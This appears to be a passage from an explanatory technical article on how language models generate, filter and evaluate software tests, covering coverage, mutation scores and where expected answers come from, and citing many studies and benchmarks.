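Finding the cheapest subset that loses nothing is a set-cover problem. Let c<sub>t</sub> be the running time of test t, and let x<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the suite keeps the test and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to minimise

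Σ c<sub>t</sub> x<sub>t</sub>

while keeping at least one test for every line, branch and mutant that the full suite covers or kills. An exact solution can take very long for large suites. A common shortcut is to keep adding the test that contributes the most new items, which is close to what MIST-RL's reward encourages.

Kammler and Sobania (2026), in *Testuary*, send the same prompt in several independent requests, remove or repair broken tests, merge the suites, and use set cover to select the subset with the shortest total running time. Before measuring anything, their tool removes tests that check whether the source code itself has changed. Such a test fails on every mutant, so set cover might keep it and drop tests of the code's behavior.

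The resulting suites covered 98.7% of branches and killed 82.9% of mutants on average, compared with 87.6% and 68.2% for CoverUp. The reduction step can't raise either figure, so the gain comes from generating, repairing and merging several suites. Answers to the same prompt apparently varied enough at random to produce complementary tests. In later phases, an agent worked on the remaining gaps and raised the mutation score to 98.6%.

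The number of tests needed to detect every detectable fault is also never more than the rank of the table, written as a matrix with 1 for "fails" and 0 for "passes". Here the rank is 2, so every other column can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of two columns, such as those for tests 1 and 9. Any faulty version that fails some test must then fail test 1 or test 9, because a row with 0 in both columns would have 0 everywhere. Fewer tests can be enough if one test detects several faults. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) uses the rank to limit the number of tests and to determine how many wrong programs to include in a benchmark built from programming contest submissions.

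A fixed budget calls for a different method, since there may be room for more tests than set cover would keep. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, choose tests that fail on different sets of faulty programs. Their system, RobustTests, has a language model write programs that pass some of a problem's existing tests but not all, and keeps one program for each pattern of passes and failures. It then selects tests as follows:

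1. Run every test on every faulty program and record the results as a row of ones and zeros.
2. Rescale the results for each program, so that a failure that few tests trigger counts for more.
3. Divide the tests into K clusters with K-means, a method that groups points around K centres and keeps each point close to its centre.
4. Sort each cluster by distance from the centre, closest first.
5. Take the closest test from each cluster, then the next closest from each, and continue until the budget is used up.

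In a worked example, a contest problem has 177 existing tests and 12 faulty programs. A model writes 75 more tests, bringing the total to 252. An input validator rejects two, and two more are dropped because all 12 faulty programs pass them. The selection step then keeps 40 of the remaining 248.

The benefit was measured by using the tests to train a model to write code, with about 40 tests per problem. The model scored 67.84 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, when trained with the selected tests, compared with 66.82 without the selection step. The gain was 1.5 points when the tests came only from the existing suites. These modest gains are in the trained model's score, which does not directly measure how many faulty programs the tests catch.

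Clustering can discard the only test that detects a fault if that test is far from the centre of a large cluster, although the rescaling in step 2 makes this less likely. Set cover guarantees that the selected tests detect every fault on its list, but not faults missing from the list. If the table for `top_k` had not included the tie-breaking bug, test 1 would have detected every bug in it, and set cover would have discarded test 9.

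## Weak tests: coverage, assertions and mutation scores

Suppose the project contains the correct version of `top_k`. Three of the ten candidate tests survive the syntax checks, the input validator, the reruns and the removal of duplicates:

```
(1)  assert top_k(["a","b","a"], 1) == ["a"]
(7)  assert isinstance(top_k(["a"], 1), list)
(9)  assert top_k(["b","a"], 1) == ["a"]
```

All three run, give the same result every time and make different calls. Test 7 still checks almost nothing, since a function that always returned an empty list would pass it. Test 1 checks which word is returned, but "a" is more frequent than "b" in its list, so the buggy version passes too. Test 9 is the only one that contains a tie and the only one that fails on the buggy version.

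Each test also executes the single line in the body of `top_k`, so a coverage tool would rate all three the same, at 100%.

### What coverage leaves out

A coverage tool records which lines or branches run during the tests, but not whether anything checks the results. This is one reason Zhu and colleagues trained their test generator on mutants instead. Without `== ["a"]`, test 9 would still have 100% coverage, but it would pass on any version that returned a non-empty list. At Meta, one of TestGen-LLM's tests raised coverage by calling a half-finished function, with a TODO comment where the assertion should have been. It passed every filter, but the reviewing engineer rejected it.

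Coverage also can't reveal missing code. The buggy `top_k` has no line for alphabetical order because its programmer never thought about it, so the coverage tool has nothing to mark as missed.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If `top_k` began with a special case for empty lists and no test called the function with an empty list, the tool would report that line as unexecuted, so no test could have checked it.

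High coverage is also easy to reach on short functions. In 2022, Chen and colleagues ran tests written by five models against HumanEval's reference solutions. For four of the models, the tests covered 94.0% to 95.7% of statements and 96.3% to 98.5% of branches. CodeGen, which had produced far fewer valid tests, reached about 78% on both.

InCoder's tests covered 94.0% of statements and code-davinci-002's covered 95.7%, but their quality was very different. When Chen and colleagues used each model's tests to choose among InCoder's solutions to the MBPP problems, the chosen solution was correct for 34.4% of problems with InCoder's own tests and 50.3% with code-davinci-002's.

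### Mutation scores

Mutation testing runs a suite on many mutants, each with one small change to the code, and counts how many the suite kills. The exact formula for the mutation score is

number of mutants killed ÷ (number of mutants − number of equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. The following program makes four mutants of `top_k` by replacing text. It uses the function `rerun` from the section on flaky tests, which runs a test in several new processes and returns "keep" only if it passes every time.

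```python
code = '''
def top_k(words, k):
    return sorted(set(words), key=lambda w: (-words.count(w), w))[:k]
'''

edits = [("-words.count", "words.count"),
         ("[:k]", "[:k+1]"),
         ("set(words)", "words"),
         ("(-words.count(w), w)", "-words.count(w)")]

def killed(mutant, tests):
    return any(rerun(mutant, t, 10) != "keep" for t in tests)

def mutation_score(code, edits, tests):
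    mutants = [code.replace(old, new) for old, new in edits]
    return sum(killed(m, tests) for m in mutants) / len(mutants)
```

The program assumes that every test passes reliably on the original and that no mutant is equivalent to it, which is true of these four mutants. The table shows the results of the three tests on them.

| Mutant | Test 1 | Test 7 | Test 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minus sign, so the least frequent words come first | fails | passes | passes |
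| `[:k+1]`, so one word too many comes back | fails | passes | fails |
| no `set`, so a word can appear twice in the answer | passes | passes | passes |
| no second `w` in the sort key, so ties come out in arbitrary order | passes | passes | fails in about half of runs |

Test 7 kills nothing and scores 0%. Tests 1 and 9 score 50% each and 75% together. The third mutant survives because no test combines a repeated word with a k above 1. This one does:

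```python
assert top_k(["a","b","a"], 2) == ["a","b"]
```

The mutant returns `["a","a"]`, so adding the test raises the score to 100%. Dropping test 7 leaves the score unchanged, so a mutant-based filter would discard it. A coverage filter that processed test 7 first would keep it and discard all the others.

The fourth mutant is the version without a tie-break described in the section on flaky tests. A single run of test 9 often misses it, so the program runs each test ten times. Mutation testing already takes a lot of computing time because the tool reruns the suite for every mutant, and the extra runs add to it.

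The score also depends on which mutants the tool makes. Without the fourth mutant, test 1 would score 67% and test 9 would score 33%, although test 9 is the one that detects the real bug.

### Equivalent mutants and real faults

A mutation tool might also replace the minus sign with `~`, Python's bitwise "not". For a whole number n, `~n` equals −n − 1, so every word's sort key falls by one and the order stays the same. The mutant therefore returns the same answer as the original for every input. If the tool counted this mutant in the total, even a perfect suite would score only 80%.

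No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual share of equivalent mutants at 10% to 15% for tools that follow fixed rules. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) still describes them as a fundamental obstacle to using mutation testing at scale.

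Some mutants differ from the original only on inputs the specification doesn't cover. For example, a mutant with the slice `[:abs(k)]` differs only for negative k. Test 10, which expects an empty list for k = −1, kills it. Including test 10 in the suite would therefore raise the mutation score, even though the test is over-specified.

Mutation testing also rests on the assumption that a suite which detects small inserted faults will detect real ones. The buggy `top_k` shows how this can fail. Of the four mutants, the one without a tie-break resembles it most, and this test kills that mutant:

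```python
assert top_k(["a","b"], 1) == ["a"]
```

The test fails in about half of runs on the mutant, but it always passes on the buggy version because "a" appears first in the list.

The evidence that inserted faults resemble real ones is mixed. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that fixed rules, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another, often miss the variety of real faults, and that language models can write more realistic ones. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites work in which mutants written by language models often caused the same tests to fail as real security vulnerabilities did. Earlier research found that inserted faults are a reasonable stand-in for human programmers' mistakes, but language models may make different mistakes.

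### Bugs in model-written code

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues studied this case in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 solutions to Python problems from four benchmarks. Half of the prompts were deliberately vague to provoke more mistakes. The researchers compared the solutions with reference implementations and found that 73,785 were faulty. They dropped every faulty solution that more than a quarter of their tests exposed, then kept only the one hardest to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066.

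They distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. For a faulty program f, a correct program p and a test t,

triggered(f, t) ⇔ output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t),

detected(f, t) ⇔ triggered(f, t) and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t).

With the buggy `top_k` as f, test 1 does not trigger the fault. Tests 8 and 9 both trigger it with the same call, but only test 9 detects it, because test 8 expects the wrong answer that the buggy version returns.

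A model then wrote a pool of tests for each faulty program. From each pool, the researchers built suites by drawing tests at random and keeping those that raised statement coverage, branch coverage or the mutation score, until the suite matched the whole pool on that measure. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and criterion. On average, suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those for branch coverage 38.9%, and those for mutation score 32.2%. All three detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults.

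Choosing tests better would not have helped much, because the whole pools triggered between 32% and 62% of the faults, depending on the benchmark, but detected only between 2.7% and 8.0%. Most of the loss came from the expected answers. The model had access to the faulty code when it wrote the tests, so many of them probably recorded the faulty behaviour as the expected answer, as test 8 does. When the researchers hid the code and had a model write new assertions from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%.

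Hamidi and colleagues conclude that mutation testing is hardly better than coverage for finding bugs in model-written code and may not be worth the effort. Their formal definition counts a mutant as killed if the function's output changes, even if no assertion fails, so a high score under this definition doesn't require strong assertions. The miss rate of about 99% also applies only to faults they chose for being hard to find. About 16% of all the faulty solutions gave a wrong result on more than 99% of the tests, so almost any input exposes them.

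### TestSuiteBench

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) evaluated coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Each agent had up to six hours to write a test suite for a complete application from a written specification. The agents received no code, so they could not copy bugs from it.

The benchmark consists of 165 open-source command-line programs in Rust, Go, C and C++. Each has a reference implementation and a large reference test suite, which an agent had written earlier by observing the program. The median program has about 7,000 lines of code and 679 reference tests. The developers' documentation was too incomplete, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write a specification for each program from its reference tests. They then looked for failures caused by unclear or contradictory specifications, and corrected the specifications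 until such failures were rare. The median specification has about 5,600 words.

Agents also made the mutants, about 74 per application. Each mutant violates one requirement of the specification, such as the meaning of one command-line option. The researchers refined the mutants to leave the program's other behaviour unchanged, and 73% of the final mutants fail exactly one reference test. A mutant that fails only one test can be unrealistically narrow, so the researchers instructed the agents to change the program's logic, and an audit removed mutants tied to particular inputs. When the researchers left out that instruction for comparison, one mutant misbehaved only for the exact website names in the test it came from.

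The validity rate is the share of an agent's tests that pass on the reference implementation. Before computing the mutation score, the researchers dropped the invalid tests, which would otherwise have counted as killing every mutant. They also ran each suite three times on the reference implementation and removed any test whose result changed. A test that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three runs, and it could then kill mutants by chance, so the scores are, if anything, slightly too high. Every mutant fails at least one reference test, so a score of 100% is possible.

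| Agent's model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by its own implementation | Cost of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

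For the fourth column, the agents wrote the whole program from the same specification. The best agents wrote mostly correct programs and mostly correct tests, but their tests missed about half of the inserted faults. This matters because the programs still had bugs. An implementation that passes 92% of the reference tests fails more than 50 of them in a median-sized application.

One cause is that the suites were too small. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Its score rose from 31.3% at the lowest reasoning setting tested to 46.5% at the highest, which cost about five times as much. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer tests than the reference and still missed 44.5% of the mutants.

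The agents also left out combinations of inputs. The specification of ast-grep, a code search tool, allows its `run` command to take several files, and one mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 killed it with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file. Another mutant ignores the JavaScript keyword `await` when the user gives no path. It survived because Claude Opus 5 had tested `await` only in Python, and always with a file name.

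Some assertions were weak too. One mutant produces a script for the Zsh command shell instead of Elvish. Claude Opus 5 tested the Elvish option, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, which is also true of the Zsh script. As in test 7, the call was useful but the test barely checked the result.

Unclear specifications seem to explain little of the weakness. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. On 30 applications with extensive documentation, tests based on the developers' documentation had a mutation score of 4.0%, compared with 25.5% for tests based on the benchmark's specification.

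Combining test suites from different models doesn't fill most of the gaps either. Tests from Claude Opus 5 killed 54% of all the mutants in the benchmark, and adding the suites from GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%.

These scores are for whole applications, where a suite has to check hundreds of requirements, and they don't apply to single functions like `top_k`. For instance, MIST-RL's suites killed a larger share of mutants on short Python problems. The faults in TestSuiteBench are also narrow by design and may not resemble the bugs that programmers or models actually introduce. There is no comparison with human-written suites for the same specifications, so it is unclear how far below a good human tester these agents are.

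### Weak tests and good code

Agents that write weak tests might write better code if told how to test. Dan Luu tried this in 2026 in *agentic testing*, asking GPT-5.6 Sol to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust from its published specification. In most of the 30 conditions, a short addition to the prompt named a testing method or tool, such as "Use test-driven development", or pointed to longer instructions. Luu ran each condition 160 times and counted the runs whose code passed every test in a hidden suite.

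Agents with no instructions about testing did better than average. In a later article, Luu says they wrote "many worthless unit tests". Agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests, and their code was worse. Agents told to use Rust's built-in test framework also wrote more tests, but their code was no better.

The weak tests in this experiment resemble `top_k(["a","b"], 1)`, where the input hides the mistake. Some agents forgot that Zstd reads certain bits in the reverse of the order it writes them, and their tests used palindromes, which are the same in both directions. In one run, the agent had identified the reversal as risky and audited its code, but still tested it with a palindrome. Zstd can also split data into four streams, and some agents tested this with four identical streams, so mixing them up would have made no difference.

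Agents often failed to apply the testing method they were told to use. Those told to use mutation testing mostly wrote ordinary tests and made a few changes to the code, and hardly any ran the method properly. Those told to use fuzzing, which means running the program on large numbers of random inputs, usually sent random bytes that the program rejected immediately. Agents generated valid, structured inputs in 10 of 160 runs, and found real bugs in half of those 10.

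Results from a newer model weakened the conclusion. Luu's *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* reports that nearly every condition solved the Zstd task. At medium effort, Astra's code passed all the hidden tests in more than 99% of runs, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the task no longer separated good methods from bad ones. Astra also fuzzed with structured inputs and found non-trivial bugs.

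On a harder task, implementing the document converter Pandoc, many of the testing methods did better than giving no instructions, though test-driven development still lagged. Luu ran each condition only 25 times on this task because the experiment cost about $90,000, and warns that the runs without instructions may have been unlucky.

Both experiments score the finished code, not the tests. Weak tests do little harm when an agent gets most of the code right at the first attempt, and time spent on a badly applied method may do more harm than the missing checks. The results therefore don't justify keeping weak tests in a suite that has to catch errors introduced by later changes.

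### Feeding surviving mutants back to the model

A surviving mutant shows a specific gap in a test suite, so it can go into the prompt for the next test. According to *Test vs Mutant*, MuTAP was the first system to do this with a language model, and it was evaluated on HumanEval and student programs. For `top_k`, the prompt would contain the correct version, tests 1 and 9, and the mutant without `set`. The model would have to find a call for which the two versions return different results, such as one with a repeated word and k = 2. The new test works if it passes on the correct version and fails on the mutant.

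Celik and Mahmoud automated this for Python, Java and C++ in *GEM*. Their tool has a model write a test suite and gives the model up to three attempts to repair tests that fail to run or pass. It then measures the mutation score, picks up to ten surviving mutants at random, and asks the model once for stronger assertions. The table shows the average results for 100 Python programs from ULT, a benchmark of real-world functions.

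| Model | Programs with a working suite | Mutation score before | Mutation score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 73% | 72.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 80.7% | 84.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 73.3% | 80.7% |

Branch coverage rose much less, by 4.5 points for Codex and by less than one point for Claude. On Java versions of the HumanEval problems, the mutation score was already about 90% and rose by about one point or less. On C++ versions, the score didn't change for any model.

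The same process generated the mutants that guided the new tests and scored those tests, so part of the gain may reflect tests written to fit those mutants. Celik and Mahmoud call for a check using other mutants or real faults. Their tool doesn't look for equivalent mutants, so some of the ten slots may have gone to mutants that no test could kill.

Meta uses the method in a system called ACH, which starts from a description of something that could go wrong. Foster and colleagues applied it to privacy, using past faults as examples. ACH prompts a model to put a similar bug into each method of a Kotlin class. It keeps the mutant only if it builds and the existing tests still pass, and so miss the fault. ACH then prompts the model to judge whether the mutant is equivalent to the original and, in a third prompt, to write a test that should fail on the mutant and pass on the original. TestGen-LLM's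 filters then check that the new test builds and passes reliably.

ACH produced 31,677 mutants from 10,795 classes. Existing tests missed 9,095 of the mutants that built, and the model classified 4,660 of these as non-equivalent. These 4,660 mutants led to 571 new tests, of which 277 (49%) covered no new lines. TestGen-LLM's coverage filter would have rejected those 277, as it rejected test 9.

Foster and colleagues also measured how many of ACH's mutants TestGen-LLM's tests kill, since those tests were written only for coverage. TestGen-LLM had produced tests for 32% of classes and ACH for about 5%, but TestGen-LLM's tests killed 2.4% of the mutants, while ACH's killed 15%. ACH had an advantage because it wrote its tests for these mutants, but the gap still supports the view that suites built for coverage miss many faults.

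Of 381 mutants that the researchers examined by hand, 137 were equivalent, and 93 of those differed from the original code only by a comment, typically one describing a bug that the model had not written. Such comments misled the model used to detect equivalent mutants, which identified only 47% of them. When a simple program first stripped the comments and removed identical copies, the combined check identified 96%, and 95% of the mutants it labelled equivalent were correctly labelled. For Meta, an undetected equivalent mutant wastes only computing time, because engineers see a test only after it has killed a mutant.

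Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They considered only about 36% relevant to privacy, but often accepted the others for covering new code or a tricky special case. WhatsApp engineers accepted 56% and Messenger engineers 90%, and Foster and colleagues attribute the difference to the teams' habits.

Other systems change how the mutants are made. AdverTest, the system in *Test vs Mutant*, has one agent write mutants that the current tests miss while another writes tests to kill them. It detected more real defects than search-based tools and earlier language-model methods. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* proposes showing the existing tests to the model that writes the mutants, so that it can target gaps in those tests without many rounds of feedback.

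*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that also uses mutants to guide test generation, but for risky code changes just before they go live. A test may fail on the changed code because of a bug or because of an intended change, so automatic checks sort the failures first, which cuts human reviewers' work by 70%. The system has stopped severe bugs from reaching production.

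The Regression Only Trap would still affect ACH and GEM if their mutants were stronger, because both accept a new test only if it passes on the existing code. Suppose the project contains the buggy `top_k` and the tool creates a mutant by changing `most_common(k)` to `most_common(k + 1)`. Test 8 passes on the buggy version and fails on the mutant, so it counts as a strong test even though its expected answer is wrong.

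## Wrong tests: where the expected answer comes from

If a project contains the buggy `top_k`, test 8 can pass every filter described so far. It parses, makes a valid call, gives the same result on every run and can kill mutants. Its only fault is that it expects `["b"]` from `top_k(["b","a"], 1)`, where the specification requires `["a"]`. Whether a tool can detect this error depends on how it gets its expected answers.

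### Three sources of expected answers

A model can predict the expected answer from the specification. A tool can also run either the code under test or a trusted reference implementation and record what it returns. The table applies each method to the call in test 8.

| How the tool gets the answer | Answer | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| a model predicts it from the specification | `["a"]` if the model applies the tie rule, otherwise perhaps `["b"]` | the code and the model agree |
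| the tool runs the buggy code under test and records the result | `["b"]` | the code still does what it did at the time of recording |
| the tool runs the correct version as a reference | `["a"]` | the code agrees with the reference on this input |

When a model predicts a test's expected answer, passing the test is evidence that the code is correct only if the model and the programmer tend to make different mistakes. If one model misreads the rule for ties and then writes both the function and the test, the test passes and the bug remains. Taking the expected answer from a reference solution avoids this problem, but the reference must be correct and the specification must allow only one answer.

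Some oracles need no expected answer, such as the rule that a program should not crash. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* that EvoSuite and Randoop rely on rules like this and on recorded behaviour, so they miss failures that depend on what the program is supposed to do. The tie-breaking bug causes this kind of failure, since the buggy `top_k` never crashes on a valid input.

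A tool can use source code to resolve imports and build objects and still get its expected answers from the specification. Liang and colleagues distinguish this use of the code from using it to decide what the result should be.

### The argument for keeping only passing tests

Meta's TestGen-LLM discards every test that fails on its first run. Alshahwan and colleagues give a short argument for this:

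1. A failing test may have found a bug, but it is more likely to contain a wrong assertion.
2. Without an automatic oracle, the tool cannot determine which of the two has happened.
3. The workflow has to be fully automatic.
4. The tool therefore keeps only the tests that pass.

Step 1 is a claim about frequencies, so it depends on the code and the model. Let q be the probability that the code gives a wrong result on a test's input, and e the probability that the test expects a wrong answer. If these mistakes are independent, and leaving aside tests where both occur, the share of failing tests that have found a bug is

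q(1 − e) / (q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e).

For a weak test writer, e might be 25%. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) found that share of wrong tests when GPT-4o wrote tests for problems from LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions. For a strong test writer, e might be 4%, about the share of invalid tests from Claude Opus 5 in TestSuiteBench. The tasks were very different, so these figures are only rough guides.

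| Share of failing tests that have found a bug | 25% of tests are wrong | 4% of tests are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code is wrong on 1% of test inputs | 3% | 20% |
| Code is wrong on 10% of test inputs | 25% | 73% |

In the top left cell, an engineer would have to read about 34 failing tests to find one bug. Meta was probably in a similar position in 2023, with older models and production code that people had already tested. In the bottom right cell, most failing tests have found a bug, so step 1 is false. A recent model writing tests for new code could come close to this.

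Step 3 is a design choice. Engineers at Meta review every test that survives the filters, so they could also have reviewed some of the failing ones, though this would have taken more of their time.

### What the filter keeps when the code has a bug

With the buggy `top_k` in the project, the filter keeps test 8 and discards test 9, the only one of the ten that reliably reveals the bug. The filter keeps a test that compares a result with a fixed value only if that value equals what the code returned. The fixed values that remain are therefore the same as if the tool had recorded them from the code's output. Even if the model works out the correct value from the specification, the filter discards the test when the code returns a different one.

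Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, measured the effect on real mistakes. They collected 287 buggy programs that students had written for four exercises in an introductory Python course, along with correct solutions, and had three tools write tests for each program. GitHub Copilot writes tests without running them. CoverUp and CoverAgent, both run with GPT-4o, keep only tests that pass and raise coverage. CoverAgent is an open-source tool modelled on TestGen-LLM.

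The researchers also recovered the candidates that CoverUp and CoverAgent had rejected, and ran everything on both the buggy program and the correct solution.

| Tool | Fails on buggy, passes on correct | Fails on both | Passes on both | Passes on buggy, fails on correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 194 | 66 | 15 | 12 |
| CoverAgent | 470 (all rejected) | 1,296 (all rejected) | 116 | 171 |
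| CoverUp | 400 (all rejected) | 235 (all rejected) | 29 | 62 |

The rejected candidates can include several for the same program, while the other figures count whole suites, at most one per program. About 60% of CoverAgent's final suites and 68% of CoverUp's passed on the buggy program and failed on the correct one. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 of the programs.

Of the candidate tests that CoverUp rejected, 63% were correct and had found the bug, the opposite of what step 1 predicts. For CoverAgent the share was 27%. These shares are high partly because every program in the study had a bug, so they do not show how often a filter would do harm in an ordinary project. One bad test is enough to make a suite fail on the correct solution, so the share of bad tests is probably lower than 60% or 68%.

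Mathews and Nagappan found the same problem in a real library. For over three years, the Morse code table in SymPy, a Python package for symbolic mathematics, was missing the initial dot in its entry for the digit 1. When they ran CoverUp and CoverAgent on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### Does regression testing justify the filter?

Alshahwan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter leaves only regression tests, which protect the software's existing behaviour. By this standard test 8 is useful, because it fails if anyone changes how `top_k` breaks ties, and a team whose users depend on the old order would want to know. This is a good defence of the filter for code that has been in use for years.

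It is much weaker for new code, which has no established behaviour to protect. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from three large Python libraries. They inserted small faults into the functions each pull request changed and kept only those that the project's own tests missed and that a model could write a test to detect.

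Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It wrote a test that ran the changed lines, and had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
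| passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that asserted the faulty behaviour were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. Tests counted as revealing the fault if they still failed when the model ran out of turns, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a default call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that error.

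The researchers ran these tests on the code from before the pull request where possible. In 99.8% of cases, that code did not have the behaviour the tests checked for, so almost none of them were protecting old behaviour.

The wrong tests also lasted as the libraries changed. The researchers inserted the same faults into versions of each library up to 49 pull requests later. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. Nearly all the others dropped out of the analysis because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The developers' own tests caught the fault in less than 8% of cases in Qiskit and pandas, and in 36% in SciPy.

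When a developer corrects such a fault, the generated test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong. Nothing in test 8 shows that its expected answer matches a bug, because it looks the same as a test written from the specification.

The faults in this study were artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Charoosaei and colleagues believe the problem comes from how regression test generators work, so a stronger model would not remove it, but they did not test one. A stronger model might notice more of the faults, but the filter would still discard the tests that revealed them.

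They recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible bug. For test 9, the report could show that `top_k(["b","a"], 1)` returned `["b"]` and that a test written from the specification expects `["a"]`. Anyone who knows the tie rule can settle this in seconds, and the passing tests can still go into the regression suite. Harman and Sengupta, who worked on TestGen-LLM, have also moved towards this view. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, quotes their 2025 paper with O'Hearn in his notes as treating source code as potentially suspicious when creating tests. The paper advises looking for the intended behaviour in text that does not execute, such as comments.

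### Whether models follow the code or its purpose

The filter can keep a test like number 8, and models write such tests more often when they predict what the given code does rather than what it should do.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave models a method from one of 24 open-source Java projects, the beginning of a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. Some prompts contained the original code and others a copy with an inserted fault. The table gives the share of correct assertions that each model accepted when the prompt included the whole class and its documentation.

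| Model | Original code in the prompt | Faulty code in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.5% | 65.4% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty, and the drop was largest for GPT-5-mini, the newest and most accurate model. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models mainly capture what the code does. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because GPT-5-mini still accepted about two thirds of the correct assertions when the code contradicted them. It may have understood the method's purpose or overlooked the fault.

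Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference. Replacing the names of tests and variables with `test0`, `var0` and so on had a larger effect, lowering the model's accuracy on developers' tests from 62.5% to 47.1%. This suggests that models infer the intended behaviour partly from names, and that tests from tools like EvoSuite, which use such generic names, are a poor starting point.

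*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, examines whole tests. On short functions, generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%. The study attributes the risk to a loss of independence, because tests written after the code can be based on the same interpretation of the task as the code.

There is also evidence that models ignore the code and rely on what they remember. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) started with Java and Python programs for which a model had written a fully passing test suite. They made a small change to each program and asked the model for a new suite in a fresh session. The study covers eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and 22,374 changed programs.

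In one example, a program reads n strings and counts the distinct ones. The researchers changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so it skips the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and expected 10, but the changed program prints 9. When a change altered what a program does, 66.5% of the new tests passed on the changed program. More than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program.

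Haroon and colleagues count this as a failure because they treat the changed behaviour as a new requirement. But if the change to `range(n - 1)` were a bug, the test that expects 10 would be right and would reveal it. The model's tendency would then be useful, but a filter that keeps only passing tests would discard that test.

The pass rate also fell, to 79%, after edits that did not affect behaviour, such as adding an empty `else` branch. Part of both declines probably occurred because the researchers kept only programs whose first suite passed completely, so a second suite would tend to do worse even if the program had not changed. The drop from 79% to 66.5% is therefore a better guide to the effect of changed behaviour than the drop from 100%.

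The studies are compatible if models combine the code with names, documentation and what they learned from similar programs in training. Haroon and colleagues took their programs from a public collection of programming exercises, which a model may well have memorized. In a private project, a model has less information besides the code, so its expected answers may follow the code more closely. Molinelli and colleagues raise a related doubt about research on model-written oracles, which often uses public benchmarks that are probably in the training data.

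One way to stop the code from influencing the answer is to hide it from the model. Tambon and Papadakis run the program on an input and show a model only the specification, the input and the output. For the buggy `top_k`, the model would have to judge whether `["b"]` is a correct result for `(["b","a"], 1)`. In their example, a model that could see the code of a coin game accepted the wrong winner. Without the code, it identified the player who moves first as the correct winner.

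The TRAILS system judges a program by the share of its outputs that a model accepts. On contest problems, its Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guesswork, 1 for perfect verdicts) was up to 39% higher than that of a prompt that showed the model the code. Tambon and Papadakis argue that checking a concrete output is easier than predicting one. Konstantinou and colleagues found instead that models were usually better at writing assertions than at judging them, but their prompts included the code.

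### Over-specified tests and a correct reference

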